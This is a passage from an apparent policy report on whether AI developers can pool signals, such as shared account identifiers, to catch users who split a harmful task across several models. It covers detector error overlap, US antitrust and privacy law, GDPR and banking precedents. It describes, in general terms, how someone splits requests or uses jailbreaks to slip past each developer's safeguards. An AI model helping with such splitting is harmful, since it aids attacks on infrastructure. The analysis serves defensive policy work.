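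However, the two detectors' mistakes are probably related, because a security consultant's ordinary work can set off both developers' filters. The second flag then adds little evidence about her beyond the first. The table shows how quickly the second flag's value falls as the detectors' mistakes overlap more.

| Innocent users flagged by the first developer whom the second also flags | Innocent users with two flags | Splitters with two flags | Share of double flags that are correct |
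|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (mistakes unrelated) | 50 | 32 | 39% |
| 1% | 500 | 32 | 6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 32 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 32 | 0.13% |

In the last row, one in 782 double flags is correct, only slightly better than one in 1,251. If the second developer flagged the consultant only because the first had warned it about her, the second flag adds no evidence.

The experiments suggest that the overlap could be large. In Sun and colleagues' main test, no detector that stayed within the limits was reliably more likely to refuse an attacker's request than an innocent request for the same piece of code. A flag from such a detector may separate technical users from everyone else. If so, a second flag raised for the same reason can't separate the man from the other technical users.

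Signals are more useful together when they have different causes. If one developer flags the man's script and another finds that he paid with a stolen card, the consultant's job explains only the first signal. A ban after a careful investigation is also better evidence than an automatic flag, because fewer innocent people will receive one.

### An experiment that would help to settle it

Developers could learn much of this from accounts they have already banned. Each could take the accounts it banned for serious misuse over the past year and privately match their email addresses, phone numbers and payment details against those of other developers' users. The search should cover all of those users, because a person who split a task well may have been caught at one company and looked harmless at another.

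The developers would also need to look for matches across companies in a comparison group of ordinary accounts with similar patterns of use. Many innocent people subscribe to two services, so the number of matches would mean little without this comparison. Reviewers who didn't know which accounts had led to bans could then read both groups' conversations, under strict legal and privacy controls, and record whether the requests at different companies were parts of one task.

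The case for pooling would be weaker if banned users seldom had accounts at other companies, or used those accounts for unrelated things. If they repeated the whole task at another company after a refusal, sharing identities might help, but the second company could also have caught them on its own. The strongest evidence for pooled detection would be harmless-looking requests at one company that supplied the missing parts of a harmful task at another, especially if the comparison group rarely showed the same pattern.

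A low count would not prove that splitting is rare, because the search would start from people who had made a mistake with at least one company and would miss anyone who used different details for each account. Developers could test whether pooled signals catch such people by hiring a team to divide harmless stand-in tasks among their services, much as the MIT researchers ordered DNA fragments from 38 companies. The developers would know how many tasks the team had split, so they could count the ones that pooled signals missed.

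## Does antitrust law stand in the way?

If three competing AI developers match account details to find someone who has split a request among them, they are exchanging information about their customers. US antitrust law allows some information exchanges between competitors and punishes others severely. The government can sue, and anyone the exchange has harmed can sue for three times their losses.

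Developers could break antitrust law in two ways. Exchanging information could make them compete less, for example if each could see the others' prices. Agreeing to refuse the same customer could count as a group boycott.

### Exchanging information about customers

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, often with evidence that the companies control enough of the market to raise prices or reduce quality. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

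In the leading case on exchanging information, *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), cardboard box makers told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The 18 companies shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the Southeast, and buyers chose mainly on price. The companies had not agreed what to charge, but the Supreme Court found the exchange illegal because it tended to keep their prices close together. In a 1978 case about plasterboard makers, the Court added that such exchanges are not automatically illegal and that judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It is very risky to share current prices for named customers and much safer to share averages of old prices.

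As with the box makers, a few AI developers dominate their market, but a competitor can't learn anything about prices from a suspected hacker's email address.

The Supreme Court allowed something close to pooled detection in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). US cement makers used to promise a builder all the cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some builders made this deal with several makers for the same job, and if the market price rose, they took the full amount from each and used the surplus elsewhere. The makers' association collected details of the contracts to catch these builders, and it also circulated information about customers who paid late. The Court allowed both practices, partly because each maker still decided for itself whether to give a customer credit.

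The cement makers, however, were protecting themselves from fraud. When a man splits his requests for help breaking into a water company's network among three developers, the main victim is the water company. The rule of reason is concerned with competition, so a court might treat catching him as a public safety benefit and give it less weight.

### Refusing the same customer

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is the leading modern case on when a boycott is automatically illegal. A buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, and that the shop first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not decide the case, so antitrust law offers little help to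 a customer whose main complaint is that he had no chance to explain himself.

The largest AI developers might well meet the test for market power. But a user they all refused would probably have to show harm to competition as well as to himself, and refusing one customer who wants to attack a water company hardly affects competition.

The risk is much greater if the customer is also a competitor. If the leading American developers agreed to refuse a Chinese developer they suspected of distilling their models, they would be jointly cutting off a rival. The Supreme Court condemned a similar arrangement in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). Dress manufacturers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and the Court held that the boycott would not have been justified even if the copying had been illegal. AI developers could distinguish their case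 by pointing to the fraudulent accounts, which each could lawfully close on its own, but they would have more trouble justifying an agreement to close them together.

Arguing that the agreement protects the public might not help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. Developers who share a list would therefore do better to show that it barely affects competition than to argue that it prevents attacks.

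### Four designs in order of risk

| Risk | What developers share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Attack techniques, such as the wording of a jailbreak | Technical information that helps each developer improve its own product |
| Fairly low if the exchange is narrow | Identifiers of suspected actors, with each developer deciding for itself | Resembles the cement makers' exchange, but can reveal who a rival's customers are |
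| High | A list of people whom all of them agree to refuse | Replaces separate decisions with a joint refusal |
| Highest | Prices or overall usage volumes | Helps rivals compete less and adds little that could catch anyone |

The second design matters most for split requests, because matching account details looks more useful than pooling conversations. Its antitrust risk depends on how many accounts the developers compare. A list of 200 accounts that each developer has investigated has little commercial value, but comparing every account could reveal that a large hospital group pays for two developers' models. Sales staff who learned this might offer the hospital group a discount to drop the other developer, or the two developers might decide not to compete for each other's customers. An intermediary that returns only matches with suspected accounts, and only to security staff, would remove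 most of this risk.

Developers could also end up moving from the second design to the third without signing anything. If they met every week, discussed each name and always closed the same accounts, a court might infer an agreement. Each developer should keep a record of its own evidence and reasons, and should be free to keep serving someone the others have dropped.

Joint refusals and price sharing are the two riskiest designs, and they are hard to rank. A joint refusal directly hurts the person refused, but it at least serves a safety purpose and may affect very few people. Sharing prices could raise costs for every customer. Sharing the volume of questions from one fraudulent account is much less sensitive than sharing a developer's total sales or a list of what its largest customers use. Knowing that the account sent 40,000 questions in a day could help another developer recognise the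 same operator.

### What the agencies have said

Companies had similar doubts about sharing information on cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a statement to reassure them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that the agencies had found lawyers were advising companies against sharing with competitors, and that they said antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies distinguished technical information about threats from information about prices, output and business plans.

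Later that year the Justice Department applied this reasoning to TruSTAR, a platform planned by the security company CyberPoint on which members would share information about attacks. CyberPoint asked for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal. The department replied that it did not currently intend to challenge TruSTAR.

The two agencies have since withdrawn more general guidance. In 2023 they withdrew policy statements on health care that had given many industries a rough idea of which information exchanges were safe. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which explained how the agencies would analyse a joint project but did not mention AI.

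In 2026, the agencies asked for comments on replacement guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told them that some technology companies wanted guidance on collaborations involving AI. RAND and several others also asked for such guidance. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on sharing information about AI security risks by early August. In November, most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted still thought guidance would be useful.

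### The exemption for cybersecurity

The 2014 statement could not stop a private lawsuit. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. The Act doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices or customer lists, so it would be a poor basis for an agreed list of people to refuse. Sharing a few attackers' addresses is probably not what Congress meant by exchanging customer lists, but comparing every user might be.

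The Act is in force, but only temporarily. It first expired on September 30, 2025. In February 2026 President Trump signed a retroactive renewal that lasted until September 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley. A stopgap has since extended it to December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A developer that built a permanent system on this exemption would be relying on a law that Congress has recently renewed for only months at a time.

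The Act also covers only some misuse of AI. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat requires an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system or the data in it. The attack on the water company fits that definition, but a request for help to grow a dangerous virus doesn't, because the harm has nothing to do with computer security. If the person used a jailbreak to get the answer, developers could argue that he had defeated a security control and that they could share the method. That argument would not apply if he had only asked harmless-looking questions.

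Similarly, fraud that steals passwords with a fake login page threatens an information system, but fraud that persuades someone to send money to an invented fiancée does not. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so developers can't bring ordinary misuse under the Act by forbidding it in their terms.

Even for the water company, the protection covers only information needed to describe or identify a threat. A question about pump controllers would be unlikely to qualify if no developer had flagged it.

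### Whether section 314(b) reaches antitrust claims

The immunity for banks that share suspicions is broader in some ways. Under section 314(b), a bank that meets the conditions is not liable to any person "under any law or regulation of the United States" for the disclosure. Read literally, this includes antitrust law. If a customer claimed that Northside and Riverside broke the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, merely by discussing her deposits, the banks would have a strong defence.

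But the clause protects only the disclosure, not what the banks agree to do afterwards. If they promised each other never to serve her, she could challenge that agreement. Courts also tend to read exceptions to antitrust law narrowly, and one might hold that "any person" does not include the federal government, which could still sue. No court appears to have decided either point.

This is a useful model for AI because it would protect the second design without approving the third. A similar clause for developers could cover exchanging identifiers while leaving each company responsible for whom it refuses.

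### A proposed exemption for AI

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a broader proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on July 23, and a companion bill with co-sponsors from both parties appeared in the House the same day, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June used nearly the same wording.

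The bill would let companies exchange information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk. These include loss of human control over AI, serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons.

| What a user is doing | 2015 Act | Proposed AI exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to break into a water company's network | Probably covered | Probably covered |
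| Seeking help with a biological weapon through harmless-looking questions | Not covered | Covered if AI could substantially help |
| Seeking the same help with a jailbreak | Arguable for the method | Covered if AI could substantially help |
| Writing messages for a romance scam | Not covered | Not covered |
| Copying a model for a Chinese developer through fraudulent accounts | Arguable | Covered if it seriously threatens national security, and probably as unauthorised access |

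The bill does not require a developer to suspect anyone before sharing information. "Identifying" a risk is a permitted purpose, so the exemption could cover a search for matches among accounts that nobody has flagged. That makes the exemption better suited to catching split requests than section 314(b), whose protection depends on suspicion. However, it would not protect against privacy or defamation claims.

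Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost exclusively for security. Anyone receiving information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. Because the exemption is a defence, a developer could still be sued and might have to go to trial to show that it qualified. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risks worse.

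The part of the bill on sharing information excludes boycotts and exchanges of prices or costs but, unlike the 2015 Act, doesn't exclude customer lists. A separate part would let competitors agree to limit the "release, deployment, use" or development of AI if they first notified the Justice Department. The ban on boycotts doesn't apply to that part. Its sponsors seem to have had delayed releases in mind, but developers could argue that refusing to serve anyone on a shared list of suspects also limits the use of AI. The notice would be exempt from public records requests. If Congress doesn't want to authorise secret blacklists, it should extend the ban on boycotts to the second part.

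Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on September 15 that the bill had been folded into the annual defence bill, but described Congress as unlikely to pass any AI proposal that year. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

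### Whether developers need an exemption

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks and other technical information under an agreement that the Forum drafted to comply with antitrust law. This suggests the companies' lawyers are fairly comfortable with the first design.

They seem much less comfortable with a joint response to distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security says American companies are not working together to stop distillation. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect it. Perhaps the companies help one another recognise a campaign and then respond separately,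 which would fit Meserole's account. A cautious antitrust lawyer would also recommend that approach.

The Just Security article comes from two people who had developed an earlier version of the exemption and advised the bill's sponsors, so they had reason to stress the obstacles. Their explanation of how the law deters companies is still plausible. A researcher who finds a threat has to ask a lawyer before calling a competitor, and the lawyer gains nothing by agreeing and may be blamed for a lawsuit. A Lawfare commentary similarly argues that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies, and it recommends a safe harbour like the one for cybersecurity.

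Others think existing law leaves enough room for companies to work together on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a commentary by the antitrust lawyer Miller, also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Almost none of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted Congress to write an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

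That concern has grown since developers began to discuss slowing AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. The Trump administration has called the companies' bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

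A private lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development at their subscribers' expense (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). These critics have good reason to worry, because an agreement to delay better products could affect every customer. Sending a competitor the payment details of someone who may be planning an attack raises a much smaller concern. The Schiff and Banks bill would protect both activities, which probably makes signal sharing harder to pass than it would be in a separate bill.

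Antitrust law probably doesn't prevent developers from sharing identifiers and then deciding separately how to act on them. But it gives their lawyers a reason to refuse, and it makes an agreed blacklist legally dangerous.

### Sharing with European competitors

A US exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law, which applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe, wherever the companies are based. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

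EU law draws similar distinctions. Exchanging plans for future prices is usually illegal whatever its effects, while the legality of other exchanges depends on the market and the data shared. The closest precedent is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish register of borrowers' credit records. The Court thought such a register would generally be lawful if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another through it, and every lender could use it on equal terms.

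AI developers would struggle to meet the first of these conditions because a few companies have most of the customers. They could meet the second by using an intermediary that hides which developer supplied a name. To meet the third, the Forum's six members would have to open their system to smaller competitors they may not trust. In Europe, an agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm and consumers receive a fair share of those benefits, but the companies have to prove this.

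### A question for the Justice Department

Developers could settle much of the uncertainty by asking for a business review letter on a specific design. They might propose matching payment details and phone numbers from accounts that one of them has investigated for serious misuse. An intermediary would send each match only to security staff. Nobody would share prices or sales figures, each developer would make its own decision, and any developer with adequate security could join.

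They should ask separately about matching those accounts against every developer's full user list, which would catch more people but is the harder antitrust question.

Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow when researchers discover an urgent threat. But developers need approval for the system only once, before they use it. The agencies can also work faster when they want to. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

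A favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs, state governments or the European Commission, and the department could change its mind. But it would give a developer's lawyer much firmer support than a withdrawn guideline. If the department refused to approve even the narrow design, developers would have strong evidence that they need help from Congress. If it approved the design and developers still shared nothing, something other than antitrust law was probably stopping them.

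## Does privacy law stand in the way?

Privacy law may be part of what stops companies from sharing these signals. It protects the customers whose information would be shared, so leaving prices and sales figures out of the exchange could resolve antitrust concerns without resolving privacy concerns.

Suppose an investigator at one AI developer notices a series of troubling questions from the man who wants to break into a water company's network. In a draft warning to a rival, she gives his name and email address, reports that he used the model 14 times over two nights from the same internet address, and quotes his questions. US law treats the quotation very differently from the rest of the message, while EU law applies one set of rules to all of it.

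### The account, the log and the conversation

The main US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications. It bars them from knowingly disclosing the contents of a communication to "any person or entity", including a rival company (OpenJurist, *18 USC 2702*).

The man's email address and the log of his visits are customer records. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *§2702 Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2026), the Act lets companies give these records to private parties but restricts giving them to government agencies. The investigator could therefore send a competitor the man's address and the times he logged on, but she would need an exception or legal process to give them to the FBI.

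If she summarizes the request instead of quoting it, she still discloses contents, which federal law defines as any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A note that he asked how to get past the password on a pump controller would count. An intermediary that compared codes for kinds of task would probably face the same problem, because a code such as "industrial equipment" describes what a conversation was about.

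The Act has several exceptions that allow a provider to disclose contents. vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (2023) lists consent as one. The official text from GovInfo (2010) also allows disclosures needed to protect "the rights or property of the provider of that service". A developer whose model a competitor is copying could probably use this exception to show another developer some of the copier's prompts. The exception fits the man's case less well, because the property at risk belongs to the water company. The investigator could argue that any misuse harms the developer, but if a court accepted that argument for every breach of the terms of service, the prohibition would cover very little.

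A company may also disclose contents to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception doesn't mention competitors. Under another exception, a company may disclose contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but only to law enforcement. A developer that deliberately scans conversations for misuse would struggle to argue that it obtained them inadvertently.

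| What the investigator sends | To a rival | To the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | Allowed | Needs an exception or legal process |
| Times of use and internet address | Allowed | Needs an exception or legal process |
| The conversation, or a summary of it | Needs an exception, such as consent or protecting the developer's property | Needs an exception, such as an emergency, or legal process, usually a warrant |

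### Whether the Act covers AI chats

All of this assumes that the Act applies to AI developers. Congress passed it long before commercial AI chatbots existed. It covers businesses that let people send and receive communications and businesses that store or process data for customers. A chatbot service resembles both but fits neither perfectly, because the user is writing to the company's own computer.

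Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act does apply, and that both prompts and answers are contents. She points out that courts have accepted for over 20 years that data passing between a person's browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a machine is at the other end. Some courts have treated search queries as contents, and a prompt closely resembles a search query. A panel reported in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought many AI chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories.

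The government seems to agree, at least when it seeks records. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when he applied for a warrant for a user's ChatGPT records. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act covers OpenAI, though she admits that the agent may have copied his usual wording for email.

A California case points the other way. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a man accused of murdering his brother wanted material from the brother's social media accounts, and Snap and Meta refused, citing the Act. The appeal court ruled against them because, according to the opinion on the California Courts website, their ability to access and use customers' information for their own business purposes "takes them outside the strictures of the Act". AI developers also use conversations for their own purposes, such as training models, so the same reasoning might let them show a rival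 what a user wrote.

The ruling is a weak foundation for a sharing scheme. The digital rights group EFF asked the California Supreme Court to overturn it, arguing that people reasonably expect these companies not to pass on their messages, even though the companies can read them. Developers also have a reason to want the Act to cover their chats. OpenAI tells the police that it will hand over users' content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, and the Act is one of its main grounds for requiring one. A developer that told one court the Act didn't apply, so that it could share chats with competitors, would find it harder to tell another court that the police need a warrant.

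### What users have agreed to

Developers could try to rely on consent, since their privacy policies already mention sharing for safety. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on May 18, says it may share personal data, including information about how people use its services, with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties". The permitted reasons include detecting illegal activity, protecting the public, and a finding "in our sole discretion" that somebody has broken its terms. "Industry peers" presumably includes rival AI developers. The policy also says OpenAI receives information from "trusted security and safety partners", so sharing could go both ways.

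Under the version of its privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, which the website ConductAtlas compares with the previous one, Anthropic may share personal data with authorities "or other third parties" if it has "a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary" for one of four purposes. These include preventing serious harm, addressing illegal activity and enforcing its terms. The policy doesn't mention other AI providers. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the change as adding clarity about when the company may share data.

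A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's New Privacy Policy* (2026), objected that good faith had replaced a warrant. That overstates the change. The earlier version already let Anthropic disclose data to third parties if it decided this was necessary to protect somebody's health and safety, and no privacy policy can override the Stored Communications Act. Still, users might react similarly if they learned that developers were routinely exchanging their conversations.

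A clause like this probably also falls short of consent. OpenAI promises to share data only "in compliance with the law", which is circular if the law allows the disclosure only because the user agreed to the policy. A court might accept a specific warning that OpenAI may send conversations to named competitors when it suspects serious misuse, but it might well reject a general clause that few people have read. The policies are more useful for customer records, which the Act already lets developers share with private parties, because they make it harder for a user to complain that the developer broke its word.

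None of this covers most business customers. OpenAI's policy excludes content it processes for them, such as requests sent through its API (the connection that lets other companies' software use its models). Their contracts govern that content instead. Anthropic's July changes also apply only to consumer accounts. A hospital's contract may forbid the developer to show its staff's conversations to anyone. Some business contracts forbid the developer to keep conversations at all. The developer can then check a request as it arrives, but it has no saved conversations to search if a rival sends a warning the following week. It may still have the customer's billing details, but these often identify only a company whose app thousands of people use.

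Ordinary users can also delete what they wrote. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless it needs them longer, for example for safety or legal reasons, and it may keep material from accounts it has banned. These exceptions work reasonably well when a request has raised an alarm, but the man's question about pump controllers looked harmless, so no one had a reason to preserve it. If he deletes it and the investigator's warning reaches that developer two months later, the missing part of his plan will probably be gone.

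### Banks outside the safe harbour

Banks had to deal with financial privacy law before section 314(b) existed, and they still do when they share information outside its protection. Northside, for example, would lack that protection if it warned a bank that hasn't registered with FinCEN. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) reminds banks in this position to consider their obligations under other US laws, such as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

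The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 generally forbids a financial institution from giving a customer's non-public personal information to an unaffiliated company unless it has told the customer and offered a chance to opt out. A money launderer would opt out, but the Act has an exception for preventing actual or potential fraud, so Northside could warn the unregistered bank about a customer who seems to be collecting money for a scammer. The exception less clearly covers a woman who deposits her own cash in amounts of $9,000, because structuring need not defraud anyone. Section 314 removes this uncertainty for registered banks by providing that sharing under its rules does not violate Gramm-Leach-Bliley's privacy provisions.

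The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts the federal government's access to customers' bank records, so it doesn't prevent Northside from talking to Riverside. It also lets a bank tell a federal agency that it has information about a possible crime, including the customer's name and the nature of the suspected activity. The agency usually needs a subpoena, a warrant or the customer's permission to see the full records.

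The two financial laws give banks a clearer legal position than AI developers have. Written exceptions let a bank tell another bank about suspected fraud and point the authorities towards a suspect. The Stored Communications Act has no general exception that lets a developer warn another developer about a suspected crime. Congress created a partial exception for computer attacks in the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, which lets companies exchange threat indicators despite other laws if they remove personal information not directly related to the threat. If the investigator can show that the man is attacking a network, that law may cover part of her message, for as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

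### The same message about a European user

If the man lives in Germany, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the whole message, because his email address, the log and the conversation are all personal data. The developer needs a legal basis for sharing any of them, most likely "legitimate interests". That basis requires that the developer have a genuine interest, that sharing be necessary to pursue it, and that the man's rights not outweigh it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) contains the same clause on industry peers as the American one and lists legitimate interests as a basis for preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

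The test is easier to pass with a short message. The developer could argue that a rival needs the man's email address to find his account, and that stopping an attack on a water supply outweighs his wish to keep the address private. Sending the rival his entire history, which might include questions about his divorce, would be much harder to justify, and sending everyone's history in the hope of finding someone like him would be harder still.

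The GDPR also has a special rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A company may process such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, so a legitimate interest is not enough by itself. It is unclear whether a suspicion counts as data about an offence, and the answer may depend on how definite the suspicion is. "This account asked about pump controllers" probably doesn't count, but "This man is planning to sabotage a water company" may well. EU legislation on money laundering suggests a broad reading, since it requires banks that handle data in this category to distinguish allegations from investigations, proceedings and convictions. The more strongly developers suspect someone, then, the more likely they are to need a specific law that allows them to share the suspicion.

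Sending the message abroad adds another condition. OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for the data of users in most of Europe, while its main competitors are American. A transfer to the United States normally requires either an EU decision that the data will be adequately protected there or a contract with standard clauses that the European Commission has approved. A group of large companies can sign such contracts in advance. This is mostly paperwork and a much smaller obstacle than the rule on offences.

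Hashing the man's email address does not necessarily take it outside privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar case, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which an EU agency had sent a consultancy people's comments with codes in place of their names. The Court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each has means it could reasonably use to identify the person.

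The hashed address is still personal data for the developer that made the hash, because that developer knows whose address it is. It is also personal data for a rival that has the same customer and finds a match, since the purpose of matching is to find him. An intermediary that holds only strings made with secret keys, as in private matching, has a better argument that it holds no personal data. Cryptography can therefore spare the intermediary some legal duties and limit what everyone else learns, which helps with the balancing test, but the developers still need a legal basis.

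### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring

These rules can defeat a system built to catch splitting, as happened in the Netherlands. In 2020 five banks, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank, formed Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). They wanted to find unusual payment patterns that no bank could identify by itself, according to Finextra's *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility*. Criminals launder an estimated €16 billion a year in the country, according to AML Intelligence (2023).

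TMNL monitored the banks' transactions together on a large scale, as the most successful arrangements in the Project Aurora simulation did, and it did not wait for a bank to become suspicious. The banks replaced customers' identities with pseudonyms and included only business customers at first. The Dutch data protection authority was still alarmed by the country's approach, which it called a "banking dragnet", according to PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024).

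The EU then adopted a regulation that allows banks to share data mainly about higher-risk customers and requires supervisors to check a joint scheme before it starts. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that the Netherlands couldn't keep more permissive rules, because the regulation applies equally to every member state. In July 2024 the banks decided that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began to wind TMNL down (O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*), three years before the new sharing rules were due to apply.

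Pseudonyms didn't save TMNL, because the regulation limits whose data banks may pool, even if the data is disguised. This matters for AI developers who hope that private matching will make it acceptable to compare all their users. Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a Dutch professor of compliance, told PONT Data&Privacy that the choice between sharing data to detect more and protecting privacy better is political. European legislators chose more privacy, which benefits launderers whose payments look ordinary at each bank.

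### What Article 75 allows

Article 75 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) permits a narrower kind of pooling. Banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties may form "partnerships for information sharing", which public authorities can also join. Members may exchange customers' identities, transactions, sources of money and risk assessments, but only where strictly necessary to meet those duties.

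They may share information only about customers who present a higher risk, who fall into certain categories that already require special checks, or whose risk a bank can't judge without knowing more. The last group makes the rule somewhat wider than section 314(b), which requires a suspicion. A European bank that finds a new customer's cash deposit slightly odd could perhaps ask its partners about her before it suspects her of anything.

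Members must assess the impact on data protection before they begin sharing information, and they must record every exchange. A bank must make its own assessment of a partner's information before turning a customer away because of it. If the bank does refuse the customer, its records must show that some of the evidence came from a partnership. Software may generate the information only if people adequately oversee the software. Members generally can't pass on what they receive, except to certain other regulated businesses or to the authorities.

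Partners may even tell each other about suspicious-transaction reports if the government office that received the report agrees. Riverside could then give Northside the answer that American secrecy rules usually forbid.

Article 75 applies from July 10, 2027. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, is writing guidelines on it with the European Data Protection Board. They plan to consult the public on a draft in the first half of 2027, so banks may have little time between seeing the final guidelines and starting to share. AI developers can't join for their own purposes, because the article is about money laundering, but it shows what European legislators are prepared to accept.

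### Emergencies and routine pooling

Some would say developers don't need a new law, because existing law already lets them act when it matters most. Suppose the man tells one model that he will poison the town's water tonight. Its developer can immediately send the conversation to the FBI under the emergency exception. It can also give the other developers his email address. If they find something alarming in his accounts, they can use the same exception to send the FBI the parts of the plan he discussed with their models. The FBI could then combine the parts without any developer reading a competitor's conversations.

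This exception works well for an emergency that somebody has recognised, but a person who splits a request carefully will rarely create one. When he asks how pump controllers communicate, the developer can't honestly claim to believe that anyone is in danger. The exception also requires a need for disclosure "without delay", which is hard to reconcile with a permanent system that compares accounts every night.

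In the United States, developers could probably begin routinely matching investigated accounts under existing privacy law, provided they exchanged only identifiers and kept their promises to users. Matching would show them that the man has three accounts, but not whether he has a plan. Employees at different companies would have to compare what he asked to find that out, and they would need a statute to do so.

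The case for legislation is stronger in the EU, even for sharing identifiers, because a list of suspected criminals may need specific legal authority, which an American statute couldn't provide. Developers could leave European users out of the system, but that would give anyone planning to split a request a reason to register as a European.

### What a statute would have to contain

A law letting developers exchange conversations would need more safeguards than section 314(b), because people tell an AI model things that would never appear on a bank statement. The EU's rules for banks are a useful starting point for those safeguards.

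| Safeguard | EU rule for banks | Possible rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | Preventing money laundering and terrorist financing; no commercial use | Preventing a short list of grave harms; no use for sales, advertising or training models |
| Minimal data | Only necessary information, mainly about higher-risk customers | Identifiers first; relevant parts of conversations only after a match and a review |
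| Deletion dates | Banks generally keep records for five years after the customer leaves | Identifiers that match nothing deleted immediately; the rest within months unless an investigation continues |
| Audit | Supervisors check the scheme before it starts and can require an independent audit | The same, with published figures for matches, mistakes and accounts closed |

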